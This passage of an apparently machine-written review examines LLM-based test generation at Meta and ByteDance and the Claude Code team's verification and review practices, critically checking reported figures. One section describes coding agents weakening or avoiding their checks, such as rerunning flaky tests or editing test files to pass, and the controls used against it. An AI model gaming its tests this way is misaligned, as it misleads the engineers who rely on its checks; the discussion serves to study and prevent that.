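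The second filter discards every failing test. A failure might reveal a fault in the code, but Alshahwan and colleagues thought a wrong assertion was more likely, and the tool has no oracle to tell these cases apart. TestGen-LLM is therefore in the Regression Only Trap by design, like CoverUp and YATE.

In a trial on 86 Instagram components, with two models and four prompts, this is how many test classes had at least one new test left after each filter:

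| Filter | Test classes with a surviving test |
|---|---|
| Builds | 75% |
| Also passes all five runs | 57% |
| Also adds coverage | 25% |

The paper's abstract describes these as shares of test cases, but the detailed results count classes. Individual attempts succeeded much less often. When Meta used the tool in late 2023, only 1,321 of 32,531 attempts, about 4%, passed all three filters. The rejected attempts waste computing time, but engineers never see them.

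Engineers reviewed the surviving tests at three "test-a-thons", events where they set aside time for testing. Alshahwan and colleagues report that engineers accepted 73%. That figure seems to leave out tests that nobody reviewed or that the team withdrew, because engineers accepted only 196 of the 339 tests submitted across the three events, or 58%. Checking the tests beforehand may also have raised acceptance. At the second Instagram event, two of the researchers looked at the tests first, and engineers accepted 36 of the 40 they ruled on. At the Facebook event, without this step, they accepted 144 of 208.

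At the first event, one test passed all three filters even though it contained no assertion, and the reviewing engineer rejected it. The tool's 17 tests from that event newly covered 1,460 lines, but a single lucky test accounted for 1,326 of them, and the median test added 2.5.

An acceptance rate measures how often engineers thought a test was worth keeping. Alshahwan and colleagues don't count how many real regressions the accepted tests later caught, or compare those tests with ones the engineers could have written in the time they spent reviewing.

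### From a privacy concern to planted faults

Meta's next system, ACH, starts from a description of a concern. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) reports its use for privacy, with descriptions taken from earlier privacy bugs. One agent creates a mutant by adding a similar bug to a class, a second judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original, and a third writes a test to kill it. All three agents used Llama 3.1 70B.

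| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants written | 31,677 |
| Mutants that build and pass all the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants left after removing those judged equivalent or unclear | 4,660 |
| New tests that kill a mutant | 571 |

A quarter of the 9,095 mutants were identical to the original code. In others, the model had only added a comment marking a bug. Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found 36% equivalent. Counting "unsure" answers as "equivalent", the second agent was right 79% of the time when it called a mutant equivalent, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. These figures rose to 95% and 96% when identical copies and added comments were removed beforehand. The researchers attribute the high scores to how obvious most of the mutants were. Mistakes in this step do little harm, since an equivalent mutant only wastes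 computing time.

Of ACH's 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM's last filter would have discarded them. TestGen-LLM produced tests for six times as many classes as ACH, but its tests killed only about 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH. ACH had an advantage because its tests were generated to kill these mutants.

In December 2024, engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). They also scored 175 tests for relevance to privacy and judged 36% of them possibly or definitely relevant.

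| Event | Tests reviewed | Accepted | Judged relevant to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 91 | 55% | 39% |
| Messenger, first round | 50 | 94% | 30% |
| Messenger, second round | 50 | 86% | 37% |

WhatsApp's engineers found slightly more of the tests relevant but accepted far fewer. Foster and colleagues suspect a difference in team culture, which would mean that acceptance rates depend partly on the reviewers. Engineers on both teams often kept tests unrelated to privacy because the tests covered non-trivial code or awkward special cases.

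ACH's prompt states that the current class is correct. If a mutant meant as a bug happens to correct a real fault, ACH therefore has the model write a test that passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code, and only the reviewing engineer can reject it. The study again counts accepted tests and killed mutants, not real faults.

### Tests that are supposed to fail

In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched from regression tests to catching tests, which should fail if a new change is faulty. Suppose an engineer who is adding express delivery accidentally changes the shop's correct `>=` to `>`. A test that expects free shipping on an order of exactly 50 passes on the old version and fails on the new one, which exposes the mistake. But if the shop has decided to charge for shipping on orders of exactly 50, the same failure is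 a false alarm.

A catching test is useful only when it fails, and somebody then has to decide whether the old behaviour or the new one is intended. TestGen-LLM avoided this oracle problem because tools that write regression tests discard failing tests. Becker and colleagues call a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one a "weak catch", whether or not the change is faulty.

The system runs overnight on changes that another model has flagged as risky. It has two workflows:

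```
"dodgy diff":
    treat the change as if it were a mutant of the old version
    write tests that pass on the old version and fail on the change

intent-aware:
    infer the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary
    list mistakes that someone could make in carrying it out
    plant each of these mistakes in the old version
    write tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant
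    run the tests on the change and keep those that fail
```

The first workflow looks for any difference in behaviour, including the one the engineer wanted. The second looks for particular mistakes. Becker and colleagues compared both with Meta's earlier tools, which wrote tests for the old version without seeing the change:

| Method | Tests written | Weak catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, without the coverage filter | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
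| TestGen-LLM, with the coverage filter | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

The paper's main claim, that tests written for the change produce four times as many weak catches as regression tests, holds for regression tests that had to add coverage or kill a mutant. The dodgy diff workflow produces only slightly more weak catches than TestGen-LLM without its coverage filter. The table counts failures, not faults, and the paper doesn't break down the confirmed faults by workflow, so it is unclear which workflow finds more faults.

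Two kinds of filter then check for false alarms. One applies fixed rules. It marks a failure down if the test runner crashed, if the test uses a badly built stand-in for another component, or if the test requires the program to call a function a set number of times. It marks a failure up if, for example, the engineer meant only to tidy the code but its behaviour changed. The old program is a good oracle in that case, because tidying should not change what the program does.

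The other filter asks several language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, how likely it is that the failure reveals an unintended change. On 600 weak catches, discarding those with the lowest scores cut the work for human reviewers by about 70%. More than 98% of the discarded catches were false alarms, but Becker and colleagues point out that a filter that discarded everything would look just as precise, because nearly all weak catches are false alarms. They believe the filter discarded no real faults. The rules and the models' scores agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. The researchers take this as a sign that each adds something, but it could also mean that some of them are poor judges.

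Team members chose which failures to report and contacted 41 engineers between mid-September and the end of October 2025. Each message described the changed behaviour and asked whether it was intended, so the engineer didn't have to read the test. Eight engineers confirmed a fault. (One passage gives seven, but the paper's rate of 19.5% matches eight.) By Meta's usual criteria, four of the eight faults would have led to serious failures. Two others led to defensive code, and engineers abandoned the changes that contained the last two.

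About four in five reports were therefore false alarms, and with only 41 cases, the underlying rate of real faults could be from about 10% to 34%. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. But up to four other engineers at a time had already done much of the sorting by examining 600 weak catches by hand in October and November, and the paper doesn't report how many hours this took. It also doesn't estimate how many faults the system missed, or assess whether ordinary code review would have stopped the four serious faults it found.

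The person who made the change knew its purpose and gave the final verdict on whether the behaviour was intended. A coding agent that had made the change could also give this verdict, but if it had misread the task, it would call the faulty behaviour intended. Any title and summary it had written could mislead the intent-aware workflow in the same way.

### Expected results from written scenarios

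*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes NL2Test, a tool at another large internet company that gets its expected results from people at the start instead. The paper doesn't name the company, but two of the researchers work at ByteDance. NL2Test starts with a short scenario in plain language and a recording of the network traffic while somebody carries it out. In one scenario, a user marks a hashtag as a favourite and then expects to see it in the list on their profile.

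NL2Test uses a model to match the steps of a scenario to recorded requests and propose what to check. Ordinary code handles the work that must be exact, such as discarding irrelevant traffic and confirming that the fields to be checked exist. An engineer then reviews the draft. Of the drafts for 51 scenarios, 42 matched the reference exactly, and 50 were usable with at most small edits. In its first nine months of use, from March 2025, NL2Test produced 3,196 tests, and engineers adopted 2,730 (85.4%).

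A written expectation is closer to a specification than the program's present behaviour is. But some scenarios include very little about what should happen. The scenario for switching an account to private lists three actions and no expected result, so the model has to work out what to check. NL2Test also drops checks on unstable values such as timestamps and counters, which prevents false alarms but means the test can't detect errors in those values.

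Adoption within the company was about 50% in two business lines with fast-changing content, where engineers often had to rewrite the checks, and 0% in one that relies on unusual network protocols.

Several teams said that adopted tests had exposed real regressions, but You and colleagues do not report how many, or how many false alarms the tests raised. One team praised a week in which its scheduled tests succeeded 100% of the time. That shows the tests were stable, but tests that check nothing would also succeed every time. The company estimates that the tool saves 30 person-days every two weeks compared with writing tests by hand. You and colleagues did not compare the tool with another one in use.

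### The Claude Code team's case for delegation

Meta's engineers mostly reviewed generated tests for code that people were responsible for writing. On the team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model also writes about 90% of the code. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, a post from November, Osmani (2026) argues that this is possible because the agent can run checks itself. He says a developer who has to check everything can supervise only one or two agents, but can run dozens or hundreds in parallel if the agents can run their own checks.

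The post supports this mainly with experience. Its one measurement comes from Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, where a separate grader with a list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. Osmani doesn't give the average gain, and the grader applied criteria that the agent hadn't invented while doing the work.

*Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026), a newsletter article from October, recommends three kinds of test. Osmani prefers the end-to-end test, which operates the whole running program as a user would, for instance by putting goods in a basket and checking out. A small test can pass while the feature is broken, because the agent and its test "share a misunderstanding", and an end-to-end test is much less likely to do so. Differential tests suit migrations, where the team keeps a list of approved differences from the old system. Property-based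 tests supply inputs that the agent would not have chosen.

This is convincing for features that don't work at all, but less so for misread rules. In the shop, an end-to-end test could buy 50 worth of goods and reach the confirmation page even with the extra 5 for shipping. To catch that, the test would have to check the fee, and somebody would have to know that it should be 0. The team's other aid, a "feature map" that lists each feature from the user's point of view with its expected results, could supply the correct fee if somebody who knows the rule writes the entries.

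The team uses several methods to stop an agent from weakening or avoiding its checks. Osmani warns that unreliable tests teach an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code, and that slow tests make it test less often. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, the team writes a rule or adds an automatic check. A course from Anthropic gives stricter advice for bug fixes. It recommends saving the test first, then blocking the agent from editing test files while it repairs the code. The course says a test that passes under these conditions proves the bug is gone, but this is true only if the test was correct.

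According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), a change then goes through several more layers. A second agent reviews it in a fresh session. Other agents search for bugs in parallel, and still others vote on each finding before anyone sees it. A security review follows, and open findings from either review block the change. A classifier uses the change's risk to decide whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's own employees use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a change that causes problems.

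For low-risk changes, the model and the automatic tests can therefore be the final check before release. The team aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. Osmani's newsletter article maintains that a human is still responsible for what ships but now reviews evidence as well as code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head, so the reviewer may have little besides the evidence and the code to rely on. InfoQ also mentions one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, so automatic review can take a long time to finish.

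Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that between June and September 2026 the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. The total number of undone changes may not have fallen, because twice as many merged changes with a 40% lower share undone would mean 20% more undone changes. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more delegation has simply let in more bad code.

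The figures come from the company that sells the tool. They count only reverted changes, so they leave out faults that nobody has noticed or that the team fixed with a later change. They also lack a comparison with a similar team that used fewer checks over the same months, so better models or other changes in how the team works could explain part of the improvement.

Nearly every automatic reviewer in this process is Claude, which again raises the possibility of shared mistakes. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) calls the process good but objects to the lack of a second model. In paddo's logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. It isn't clear how paddo chose the 51 changes or decided which bugs were serious. The logs also don't include a second review of the same changes by Claude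 in a fresh session, which is the most important comparison. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh Claude session caught more planted faults than GPT-5.5 did, so a second Claude review might also have found some of the 29 bugs.
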